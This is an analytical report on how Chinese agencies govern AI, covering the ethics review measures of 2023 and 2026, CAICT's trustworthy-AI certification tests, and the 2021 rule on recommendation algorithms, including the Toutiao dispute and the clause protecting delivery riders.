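Ethics review in China began mainly in medicine and the life sciences, where a committee checks, for example, whether patients in a trial have given informed consent. The 2022 opinions extended ethics review to AI but left out most of the practical details. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes the opinions and other early ethics documents as general guidance with few workable rules.

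The science ministry supplied those rules in its trial measures on ethics review. Nine other bodies co-signed the measures, including the industry ministry and the military's science and technology commission, but not the cyberspace regulator. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) dates the measures to 7 September 2023 and their publication to 8 October. The measures took effect on 1 December.

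Under the 2023 measures, a committee has at least seven members, including scientists in the relevant field and experts in ethics and law. It must include both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again.

It is not entirely clear which AI companies need a committee. In CSET's translation, the 2022 opinions require a committee at organisations that work in AI "or" do ethically sensitive research. The Chinese wording of the 2023 measures has no "or", and the more natural reading is that an AI company needs a committee if its research touches on sensitive areas. A company without a committee can ask another organisation's committee to review its work.

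The head of a project first assesses its ethical risks. If the rules cover the project, he or she sends the committee a plan, an account of the funding, and measures for preventing harm and handling emergencies. At least five members meet to consider it. They can approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and any decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. They normally have 30 days to decide, or 72 hours in a public emergency. For low-risk projects, two members can carry out a simpler review.

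For AI projects, the committee considers whether the design and use of algorithms and models are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether the plans for assessing risks and responding to emergencies are sound. After approval, it checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. The project's head must also report changes that might affect the risks.

Some projects need a second review, by at least five experts whom a local government or the relevant ministry selects. Two-thirds of the panel must agree, and members of the company's own committee cannot take part. The science ministry's list of such projects has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine, such as research that alters human embryos. The other three cover:

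- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The entry on public opinion suggests that the cyberspace regulator, which did not sign these measures, was not the only agency concerned about social stability. The science ministry may have borrowed the concern from the regulator's earlier rules, but it still chose to include it. The entry on autonomous systems comes closest to addressing loss of control. It would cover AI that makes decisions in a dangerous setting, but might not cover a general-purpose model still in the laboratory.

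The committee's independence is also doubtful. The company sets up and funds the committee, and an applicant who disagrees with a decision appeals to the same committee. The rules on outside members and conflicts of interest help, but a committee would need unusual confidence to stop a project that its company's future depended on.

### What happens if a company ignores the rules

The principles and norms carried no penalties, but the 2022 opinions listed several. The authorities or funders could stop the research, recover grants, withdraw honours and professional certificates, and temporarily exclude the offender from government-funded projects. Officials and Party members could also face discipline. Most of these measures would hurt a university professor much more than a private company that funds its own research.

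The opinions also made the company primarily responsible for investigating violations by its staff. If the company or its managers were suspected, the case would go to the authority that supervised them.

The 2023 measures specify more offences, including starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and forging documents. They also fill a gap by having the provincial science and technology department organise the investigation when a private company has no supervising ministry. The measures set no fines of their own, so the authority with jurisdiction has to apply a penalty from another law or regulation. The case can go to court if the violation causes damage or amounts to a crime.

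Sheehan reported in January 2022 that the ministry was encouraging leading technology companies to set up committees and audit their products. By April 2023 many AI companies had started to do so voluntarily, according to an earlier Han Kun commentary. The commentary gives no figures, and the existence of a committee does not show that it ever rejected a project.

### The industry ministry takes charge of AI ethics

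On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry announced separate trial measures for AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). It had issued them with nine other agencies, including the science ministry and the cyberspace regulator. The final Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when issued. Accounts that date the measures to 2025 refer to the draft, which the industry ministry published that August and which is available as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

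The measures keep the committee system, including the 30-day limit and the yearly checks. Applicants must now describe their algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended users. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Companies can also pay for help from new "service centres", which may review a project or conduct its second expert review, but not both.

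Several things changed between the draft and the final version:

| | Draft, August 2025 | Final measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agencies | 11 | 10 |
| Duty to set up a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | AI organisations, in line with the 2023 measures |
| Risks that applicants must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected applications |
| Laws named as a basis for penalties | Law on science and technology progress | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

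The change to the risk assessment matters most for frontier-model risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. That is misuse, which the final measures no longer explicitly require applicants to consider. A committee could still ask about it, because applicants must also plan for possible ethical risks in general.

The measures treat human control more practically than the 2021 norms did. Reviewers ask two questions that an engineer can answer: whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operations, and whether the system can cope with extreme conditions. However, the measures do not repeat the broad requirement that AI always remain under human control, or the 2019 call to study more advanced AI.

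The added laws give the authorities more ways to punish a company, including large fines for privacy violations. But SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) notes that the measures still have no penalties of their own. A company that skipped a review without breaking data or network rules might face little more punishment than under the earlier system.

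The list of projects needing a second expert review contains only the three AI entries from 2023. Companies can skip that review if they have already registered or obtained approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, provided that process covers ethics. This could leave many decisions about public-facing AI with the cyberspace regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) says companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm, but the articles it translates contain no such requirement.

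Article 29 leaves the science ministry with overall supervision of research ethics and puts the industry ministry in charge of AI ethics, together with other departments. The industry ministry also leads in interpreting the measures. Sheehan suggested in 2022 that the spread of AI into cars and medicine might give that ministry a chance to play a larger role. The 2023 reorganisation reduced the science ministry's role, and by 2026 the industry ministry had taken over the AI part of the system that the science ministry had built.

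The industry ministry has experience testing products, which may make its reviews more practical, but it also has a duty to help the industry grow. The measures devote a chapter to services and promotion. In its published explanation, the ministry presents the exemption from second reviews as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and it gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of the growing risks.

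In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces and cities that host national AI industry zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions two risks, algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI.

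## The industry ministry's tests for trustworthy AI

Years before it took charge of AI ethics reviews, the industry ministry dealt with AI risk mainly by having products tested. It left most of this work to its research institute, CAICT. CAICT worked through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies, universities and government bodies that it led in practice. Companies volunteered their products, and those that passed received a certificate. The tests looked for faults in products with a known use, such as news apps and face scanners. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the tests measured whether a general-purpose model could do something dangerous before 2023.

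### The alliance and its members

The four agencies behind the 2016 AI plan also led the founding of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in October 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021) examined its March 2020 membership list in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*. Of the 567 named members, 511 were companies, and the alliance described itself as market-driven. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the top-tier seats, compared with 9% in the bottom tier.

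The alliance existed mainly to help the industry grow. It organised conferences, training and competitions, and it helped the government choose which companies to subsidise. In 2018 the company iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI contest. The prize was 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan (about US$3 million) investment from a state-backed fund.

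Few of the alliance's specialist AI companies worked on general-purpose AI. Luong and Arnold counted 158 members that worked only on AI. About 29% sold business services such as AI-assisted consulting and marketing, 7% sold facial recognition, and only 2% built general-purpose tools and frameworks. The count excludes large firms with several lines of business, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, which could best afford to train a large model. The 2% figure therefore understates the alliance's involvement in general-purpose AI, but most companies that might want a certificate sold a specific product.

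### The committee that the cyberspace regulator requested

In early 2019 the cyberspace regulator asked the alliance to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) pieces together the committee's first year from a slide deck that the alliance put online in 2020. According to Sheehan, the regulator had plenty of experience controlling content but limited technical expertise in AI, and relied heavily on outsiders.

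The committee first worked on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which content, goods or tasks each user sees. It drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also drafted technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance had turned the news requirements into a test, with a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation.

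The work on deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, was less advanced. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes. It also started writing a method for evaluating detectors and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video. Little is known about that system.

The third subject was "content security" (内容安全), which mostly meant using AI to find illegal material online. *Anquan* clearly means security here, and AI was used for censorship rather than treated as the source of the danger.

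All three subjects came from the cyberspace regulator's field. Some of the engineers best placed to examine AI systems were therefore working on online content because the content regulator had asked them to. This is fairly good evidence that the division of duties steered attention, though it did so by letting another agency set part of the agenda for the industry ministry's testers. But CAICT had been testing AI products since 2018, before the request, and the alliance also certified products with little connection to censorship, including deep learning software and turnstiles that recognise faces.

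The committee's work let the regulator try out ideas for its later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which was one reason for companies to take part. According to Sheehan, a certificate did not fully protect a company from legal trouble, but it gave an early idea of where regulation was heading. It was also a selling point with government buyers.

### The white paper of July 2021

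CAICT opened its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" to companies in April 2021, according to MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021). It explained what "trustworthy" meant more fully three months later in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the e-commerce company JD.

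The preface quotes Xi's 2018 speech on controllable AI and then turns to the AI principles of the G20, the group of large economies. The authors' aim was to turn principles like these into things that engineers could build and check. They list five characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- it is reliable and controllable;
- it is transparent and explainable;
- it protects data;
- it is clear who is responsible for what;
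- it is diverse and inclusive.

MacroPolo found that the list is almost identical to one from the consulting firm Deloitte and close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The preface also names "stability" as a core concern, which here means an AI system's ability to keep working properly when someone attacks it, not public order.

Much of the advice is technical. It includes wider use of federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their raw data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that outsiders can't easily recover one person's records. The advice also includes more legislation and commercial insurance for AI.

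A mid-2021 paper from the industry ministry's own institute goes well beyond product testing when it recommends caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. So at least some people at the institute had thought about more capable systems by then and were willing to recommend caution in public. The ministry's duties did not prevent that, but they may have had more influence on which concerns became tests, since a company could pay to have its face scanner checked but had no commercial reason to ask for a check on general intelligence.

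### Robustness, explainability and control

Wang Yuntao of CAICT summarized the criteria in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), which divides the work into design, development and testing, and operation. He presented it in March 2023, so some details may be newer than the first certificates.

Robustness, which Wang calls stability, is a system's ability to resist malicious attacks. He cites RealAI, a company that reportedly unlocked 19 mobile phones with a pair of glasses designed to fool their facial recognition. A tester can measure this kind of weakness by showing the system altered faces and counting how often it accepts the wrong person.

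Explainability means that people can understand a system's decisions. Wang's framework covers explanations of the algorithm, what the system does and what it is meant to achieve. Explanations are harder to score, because a customer may not understand one that satisfies an engineer.

Controllability depends mostly on design and supervision. Developers should design the system so that a person can take over, and operators should monitor it while it runs. For example, a guard should be able to open a turnstile when its scanner fails. This requirement is sensible for a machine that doesn't prevent the guard from stepping in, but it does much less to address loss of control over a highly capable system.

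CAICT issued its first trustworthy-AI certificates for facial recognition in November 2021. Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022) reported that CAICT added a separate assessment in March 2022 of how mobile apps handle facial data, for example when people log in with their faces. Wang mentions that some apps photographed users' whole bodies without notice during a face scan, which led experts to advise people to be dressed before scanning their faces.

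### Checking a recommendation system

Wang sets out the requirements for recommendation algorithms in the most detail. He follows a request from when a user opens an app to when the results appear, and attaches duties to steps along the way. The right-hand column below gives the kind of fault an examiner could find by checking each duty.

| Step | Requirement | Fault an examiner could find |
|---|---|---|
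| The user sends a request | Users can know about and decide on the use of the algorithm, and can complain | No way to refuse recommendations; complaints that nobody answers |
| The system collects data | The company reviews whether collection is lawful | Data taken without consent |
| The system stores data | The company classifies, encrypts and secures it | Personal records left unencrypted |
| The algorithm chooses items | Staff can push items down the ranking or spread out similar ones | No means of intervening |
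| Throughout | The company logs users' behaviour, the available content and the recommendations | Missing logs, so that nobody can reconstruct what happened |

An examiner could check most of this from documents, settings and a sample of logs, without understanding the model deeply. A company could use the control required for intervention to suppress a medical scam, but also a news story that officials disliked.

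Wang also wants companies to break the "information cocoon", in which people see only more of what they already like. Party media had complained about this in news, but Wang treats it at least partly as a problem of product variety. He wants the system to learn from what users reject, suggest categories close to their recent clicks and show seasonal goods before a holiday.

Wang describes what CAICT thought a good system should have, but he gives no pass marks and does not say which of these requirements counted towards a certificate.

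### What the tests could detect

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work is similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes, divides CAICT's 2021 tests into three categories. "Product service testing" and "application maturity" seem mainly to have measured a product's usefulness, such as how well it translated. The third, "trustworthiness risk evaluation", included many checks on content governance, but the researchers could not find out what kind of content these concerned. They concluded that the 2021 programme had limited relevance to safety.

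That judgment is a little harsh if safety includes ordinary accidents and fraud. Robustness tests can catch a face scanner that opens for a stranger, for example. Practices like keeping logs and planning for a human to take over would also be useful with much more capable systems.

None of the published criteria measured the general capabilities that make frontier models risky. CAICT based its tests on a product's intended use, but a general model has no fixed list of uses. A model that scored highly on a translation test might also be good at writing malicious software, which the test would not detect.

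Wang's presentation covers deep synthesis, the regulatory term for generating or altering text, images, audio or video with deep learning. He wants developers to filter "undesirable information" out of the training data so that the system can't generate it. This is meant to limit what a model can do rather than catch bad output afterwards. The same method could in principle keep a model from learning how to make weapons, but Wang doesn't mention weapons. His other examples are personal data and faces.

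The industry ministry's duties may partly explain why China had no such tests in 2021, but timing explains it at least as well. The United States and Britain set up their AI safety institutes only in late 2023, so the gap was probably not peculiar to China.

### Technical progress or paperwork

In early 2022 Sheehan thought rigorous tests might speed up research on making algorithms understandable. Certification might instead become "bureaucratic rent seeking", with officials extracting fees and favours from companies that needed approval.

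MacroPolo cites ImageNet as a reason for optimism. This image-recognition contest gave researchers a common measure and helped computer vision improve quickly. Tests for robustness or explainability might bring similar progress, even if the first versions were crude. But researchers would need to see the questions and the scores, and CAICT published too little for outsiders to compare one certified product with another.

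Several facts give the pessimistic view some support. CAICT led the alliance whose members it certified. According to Luong and Arnold, the alliance had also argued that bodies like itself, rather than private companies, should lead on standards for AI chips. Companies used the test results as advertising. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a 2024 headline announcing that Baidu's cloud business had reached the "highest level" in a CAICT assessment, which was for knowledge management. These facts don't prove that the tests were meaningless, and Sheehan gives no figures for fees or failures that would settle the question.

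The certificates also lacked strong political backing. The white paper was not binding on companies. As of January 2022, the ministry's leaders had issued no policy of their own on trustworthy AI, although outsiders often took CAICT's views to be the ministry's.

CAICT's testing has since moved closer to the risks of frontier models. In September 2023 the alliance set up a committee on AI safety and security under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the Cyberspace Technical Committee. By 2024 CAICT was testing large models for violent content, gender bias and breaches of "public order and morality". It also tested for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. In December 2024 the alliance published voluntary safety commitments by Chinese developers that largely resemble those of companies abroad, according to AI Frontiers'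 *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The cyberspace regulator, however, runs the compulsory testing of models before release, and in 2026 Sheehan described the industry ministry's part in AI policy as "tech support".

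## The cyberspace regulator's rule on recommendation algorithms

The cyberspace regulator had already spent more than a year punishing companies that relied on recommendation algorithms when it asked CAICT's engineers to study the algorithms in early 2019. On 31 December 2021 it issued China's first binding rule devoted to them, jointly with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority (the "market regulator" below). The rule grew out of a dispute over who decides what news people see, but the final version also covered delivery riders' pay, online prices and fraud against older people.

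### Toutiao and the missing editor

ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. Toutiao gathers articles and videos, and its algorithm picks a different stream for each user. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China.

In a December 2016 interview with the business magazine *Caijing*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, described Toutiao as a neutral platform that matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. He did not want to teach users values, denied that Toutiao was a media company and saw no need for an editor-in-chief. This position was politically risky that year because Xi had recently told official media that their surname must be "the Party", and the authorities already restricted what private outlets could publish about public events.

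On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, answered him in an editorial that did not name Toutiao. The paper argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more, to guide public opinion and defuse social conflict.

The criticism grew through 2017. On three consecutive days in September, the newspaper's website published articles attacking recommendation algorithms. The first blamed the spread of vulgar content on algorithms making decisions that editors used to make. The second was about the "information cocoon". The third was about copyright and the harm to content creators, and ended with a call for companies to discipline themselves and for the government to improve its rules. Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" through state media and found that until late 2016 it had appeared only once every couple of months, usually in passing. He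 reads the September articles as a signal to regulators.

The penalties followed quickly. In December 2017 the cyberspace regulator's Beijing branch summoned managers from Toutiao and another app to lecture them about vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its Society Channel, a feed of social news, with a "New Era Channel", which was named after one of Xi's slogans and carried news in line with the Party's message. At a company event in January 2018, a senior engineer explained how the app worked.

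This did not help much. In March state television accused Toutiao of showing users dubious medical advertisements. In April the cyberspace regulator and the National Radio and Television Administration, which oversees broadcasting, each summoned the company. The cyberspace regulator then ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised in public and promised to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

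Some of the complaints were fair. In 2016 a student died after a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on Baidu. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that the team put more sexual content into people's feeds whenever user numbers dipped. But human editors can also run bad advertisements and vulgar stories, so these problems don't fully explain why officials singled out algorithms.

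Sheehan thinks the Party objected mainly to losing control over which stories were prominent. At a newspaper or an ordinary website, officials could always hold someone responsible for putting a story on the front page. Toutiao left that choice to a program that followed each reader's tastes. The company's first concession supports his view. Officials had complained about vulgarity and a missing permit, but Toutiao responded by giving its users more political news.

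### From penalties to rules

A download ban punished ByteDance without making clear to other companies which algorithms were acceptable. The regulator first addressed this in December 2019, with its Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem. Under these rules, platforms should promote positive content and resist negative content, and must not show illegal content. They had to apply the same categories to personalised feeds and have staff keep lists of "hot topics" and "top searches" politically suitable.

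The 2019 provisions were mostly about content, and algorithms were a side issue. They required platforms to respect users' right to "make selections", for example, but did not explain what users could select. A month earlier, the regulator and two other agencies had issued provisions on online audio and video to deal with deepfakes. Sheehan describes this as a common pattern in Chinese technology policy, in which regulators issue a rule quickly, see where it falls short and then issue another.

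The COVID-19 pandemic slowed the work in early 2020. That December, the Party's Central Committee published a five-year outline for building a society based on the rule of law. Its long list of tasks for internet law included measures to regulate new technologies such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Sheehan counts this as a success for the cyberspace regulator, which had made itself the main authority on both subjects and then got them onto the Central Committee's list. This is plausible, although he infers it from the order of events, and the Party has not published who proposed the wording. The regulator was also the office of a Party commission, so it was well placed to make suggestions and may have helped write the instruction in the outline. When it later published the final rule, its official Q&A cited the outline as the first reason for the rule.

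The rule also came during a wider campaign against large technology companies. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Paul Triolo argued that Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms had expanded into many parts of the economy with little regulation, and that their predatory practices had caused a backlash. Xi had begun to say that technology companies should benefit society as well as make profits. On this account, some rule on algorithms was likely in 2021 whichever agency wrote it, though a different agency might have included less about public opinion.

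### How the regulator drafted the rule

Most of the drafting took place in private, but Sheehan reconstructed the usual procedure, partly from conversations with advisers. For this rule, it went roughly as follows:

1. One of the regulator's bureaus took the lead. There are more than a dozen, and outsiders can sometimes identify the right one from the address for public comments. In this case it appears to have been the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law.
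2. The bureau consulted lawyers, engineers, think tanks and companies. A single regulation can involve more than a hundred experts. Some only give general advice, while others draft parts of the text.
3. The bureau circulated its text to the regulator's other bureaus, and then to other ministries.
4. The regulator published a draft in its own name on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September.
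5. The regulator revised the draft and sent it round the relevant ministries again.
6. A meeting of the regulator's leadership adopted the final text on 16 November, and the three co-signatories agreed to it.
7. The heads of all four agencies signed the order on 31 December. The regulator announced it on 4 January 2022, and it took effect on 1 March.

The order itself is good evidence that the cyberspace regulator drafted the rule. According to the Chinese text that DigiChina reproduces, the regulator "deliberated and adopted" (审议通过) the rule, while the other three agencies "agreed" (同意) to it. Those agencies still had at least two chances to ask for changes, before and after the public draft, and a ministry that never signed could have done the same.

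### What companies had to do

The rule covers five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. The rule applies to online services from social media to ride-hailing, but Rogier Creemers noted in the DigiChina discussion that the drafters did not intend it to cover algorithms that government bodies use.

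Many of the content duties come from the 2019 provisions. Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", which in practice means promoting material the Party approves of. They must show this material on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows, and have a way for staff to intervene. They must also delete and report illegal content, and may not use keywords for illegal or harmful content to describe a user's interests.

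Creemers thought the rule added to China's existing controls. Censors remove information and propaganda departments produce it, but there is now so much online that the order in which people see it matters at least as much. The rule was the regulator's first comprehensive attempt to control that order.

Article 14 bars companies from manipulating topic lists, hiding information or promoting it excessively to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to adjust the same lists in favour of mainstream values. Pushing a story up the rankings could therefore break the rule or comply with it, depending on whether the story reflects those values.

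The rule requires companies to tell people that they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the basic principles behind them. Companies must let users delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics. Users must also be able to switch off personalised recommendations or the whole recommendation service, and the company must comply immediately. If an algorithm seriously affects someone's rights or interests, the company must explain it.

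These rights were hard to apply. Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that tags are only a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, chooses videos. The app also tracks which videos someone watches and for how long, and a user can't usefully edit thousands of such records. She expected that most people unhappy with Douyin's recommendations could only turn them off, and that few would want to because they make the app enjoyable.

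In a 2022 commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, a Chinese IT professional described trying the new switch for turning off recommendations. The main apps had added one, but he had trouble finding it in several of them. When he turned off recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, one of its pages showed him no more than three new items a day. He suggested requiring companies to get people's express permission before personalising anything, and he doubted that regulators could check whether companies were really auditing their algorithms. The effects of a recommendation system are harder to detect than a banned article because they appear only in statistics on many people over a long time.

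The remaining duties concern how companies treat particular groups and each other. The authorities can fine companies under the rule for breaching some of the duties, but must rely on a different law for others.

| Subject | Main duty | Fine in the rule itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved content | Promote mainstream values, especially on front pages and topic lists | No |
| Illegal content | Stop it spreading, delete it and report it | No |
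| News | Hold a permit; publish no fake news generated by algorithms | No |
| Manipulation | No fake accounts or likes; no rigging of lists to sway opinion | Yes |
| Users' choices | Explain the service; let people switch it off and delete tags | Yes |
| Addiction and overspending | Do not design algorithms that encourage either | Yes |
| Children and older people | Protect children from harmful content and addiction; help older people avoid fraud | No |
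| Workers | Protect pay and rest; improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay | No |
| Consumers | No unreasonable price differences based on people's habits | No |
| Competitors | No monopolistic conduct or unfair obstruction | No |
| Filing | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people | Yes |

The fines were small. In August Creemers called the draft's maximum of 30,000 yuan (US$4,600) minimal for companies with billions in revenue. He traced it to a 1996 limit on the fines that ministries could set in their own rules, and expected the amount to rise because the legislature had just revised the law on administrative penalties. The final rule raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan (about US$16,000). Officials can fine a company only if it refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. They must also order such a company to suspend content updates,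 which could cost a news app far more than the fine.

Neither the worker and consumer clauses nor the duty to promote mainstream values carries its own fine. The August draft included a fine for failing to show suitable content on front pages, but the drafters removed it. So the penalties alone don't prove that the authorities cared more about censorship than about economic harm.

### What changed after the draft

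In the August draft, which DigiChina also translated, the cyberspace regulator was the only agency in charge of supervision. In the final rule it coordinates the work, and telecommunications, police and market authorities supervise companies within their own fields.

The competition clause is the clearest sign of another agency's influence. Article 15 bars companies from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other online services, disrupt them, or engage in monopolistic conduct. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for the clause in exchange for signing the rule. The regulator was then taking action against several large platforms, and the clause falls within its duties.

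The August draft already prohibited "improper competition" and self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products, in its article on manipulated rankings. The final version has a separate article on competition, which covers monopolies but no longer explicitly mentions self-preferencing. The market regulator probably widened the existing ban and rewrote it in the language of antitrust law.

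The origins of other additions are harder to trace. The drafters added protection for older people and a duty to guard against telephone and online fraud. The Ministry of Public Security may have wanted the fraud provisions, since the police handle fraud. The drafters also added a ban on using algorithms to generate fake news, similar to one in the regulator's 2019 provisions on audio and video.

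The final rule dropped some of the draft's protections for users. It no longer required companies to avoid "discriminatory or biased user tags", and it let people delete their tags but not revise them. Under the draft, users who believed an algorithm had seriously affected them could demand an explanation and a remedy. The final rule requires an explanation but leaves any remedy to other laws. The four agencies did not explain these changes, which would have made the rule easier for companies to follow.

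### Delivery riders and the worker clause

The most surprising duty is in Article 20, which protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. This duty has no obvious connection to online content, and none of the four agencies that signed the rule is responsible for labour.

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered food, mostly on electric bikes and scooters. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, shared 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated pay. As the companies competed, they kept cutting the time allowed and the pay.

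In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders who ran red lights and drove against traffic to meet impossible deadlines, and some who died. It drew heavily on the work of Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying riders. The article spread quickly online. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators complained that this moved the burden to customers, and state media joined in the criticism.

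On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month the market regulator and the cyberspace regulator led seven agencies in issuing guidance on riders' rights. Platforms were to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the cyberspace regulator included a clause on workers in the draft of its rule on recommendation algorithms.

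Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the public anger had led to the clause. This is unusually direct evidence of how a provision got into a Chinese rule. The clause was already in the August draft, before the market regulator co-signed the rule, so it doesn't seem to have been a late concession to that regulator. The later revision made the clause slightly more specific by mentioning pay, rest and holidays.

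Sheehan says the regulator was sensitive to public anger because its job was to monitor and censor online discussion. This fits the explanation based on duties, though it is slightly unexpected that watching social media for signs of trouble led the agency to address a labour problem in a rule about algorithms. But the State Council had acted seven weeks before the draft appeared, so the regulator was also following the leadership.

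The clause had some effect. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan said in a public filing that its algorithm made four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. It is less clear that riders' lives improved much. Many of them had no proper contract, which would make it harder to use the labour laws the clause depends on.

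The authorities were much less tolerant when riders organised themselves. Police often detained strike leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan sees this as the officials' standard approach of suppressing collective action while dealing with the grievance behind it.

### The guiding opinions of September 2021

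On 17 September 2021, during the comment period for the draft rule, the cyberspace regulator and eight other bodies issued a three-year plan for governing online algorithms, titled Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms. The other eight were the ministries for science, industry, public security, education, and culture and tourism, the market and broadcasting regulators, and the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

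The opinions are guidance and set no penalties. The nine bodies wanted a system to monitor, assess and register algorithms and to punish violations. They wanted to identify "high-risk" algorithms, and listed risks to ideology, social fairness, morality, economic development and "social management". They also aimed to make Chinese algorithms "independent and controllable", meaning independent of foreign technology.

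In Sheehan's view, the cyberspace regulator was clearly the lead author, but he noticed references to "trustworthy" algorithms and to ethics review committees in companies, both of which were new to its documents. He thought the industry ministry and the science ministry had probably asked for them.

The Chinese text, which DigiChina prints below its translation, mostly supports him. Its general aims include the phrase 安全可信, "safe (or secure) and trustworthy", which the translation renders as "safe, reliable". The opinions also tell companies to set up a "science and technology ethics review system" (科技伦理审查制度), a phrase the translators left out of the paragraph on companies' responsibilities. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) includes it. A review system need not involve a committee, but the science ministry had proposed both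 seven weeks earlier in its draft on research ethics.

The evidence is stronger for the ethics phrase than for "trustworthy". The industry ministry's institute published its white paper on trustworthy AI in July 2021, so the timing is consistent with the ministry requesting the word. But the committee that the cyberspace regulator requested in 2019 had already helped produce a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation, and the regulator could have picked up the word there instead.

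The final, binding rule added ethics review to Article 7's list of management systems that a company needs. The August draft had not included it. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a legal commentary from March 2022, confirms that the drafters added it after the public draft to encourage companies to take ethics seriously. The commentary also praises the 2019 principles by the science ministry's expert committee.

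The science ministry did not sign the binding rule. Companies that breach Article 7 can be fined, so the rule backed the ministry's idea with a penalty that the ministry could not provide. Only the cyberspace regulator and the co-signatories received the power to impose that fine. This division matches the agencies' duties fairly well, but the ministry may also have had less interest in supervising news feeds. The agencies did not publish an explanation for its absence.

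The list of signatories therefore understates the science ministry's influence on the text, but it is a better guide to who could enforce the rule. If the ministry's experts had wanted the rule to cover more advanced AI, they could also have suggested that during the consultations among ministries. Neither the opinions nor the rule contains anything resembling the 2019 call for research on more advanced AI, and there is no public record of whether anyone proposed it.

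### What "social stability" covered

Neither the recommendation rule nor the guiding opinions contain the phrase "social stability" (社会稳定). The regulator had used it in December 2019, when it explained the provisions on audio and video and warned that deepfakes could damage social stability and create political risks. In 2021 it referred more often to "order". Its answers to questions about the final rule describe threats to the order of communication, the market and society, and give algorithmic discrimination, addiction and charging regular customers higher prices as examples.

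The three kinds of order involve different concerns. The clauses on mainstream values, licensed news and public opinion are about political control. They make little sense as consumer protection, since they let the authorities influence what users see whether or not users object. These clauses came first, and the dispute with Toutiao best explains them.

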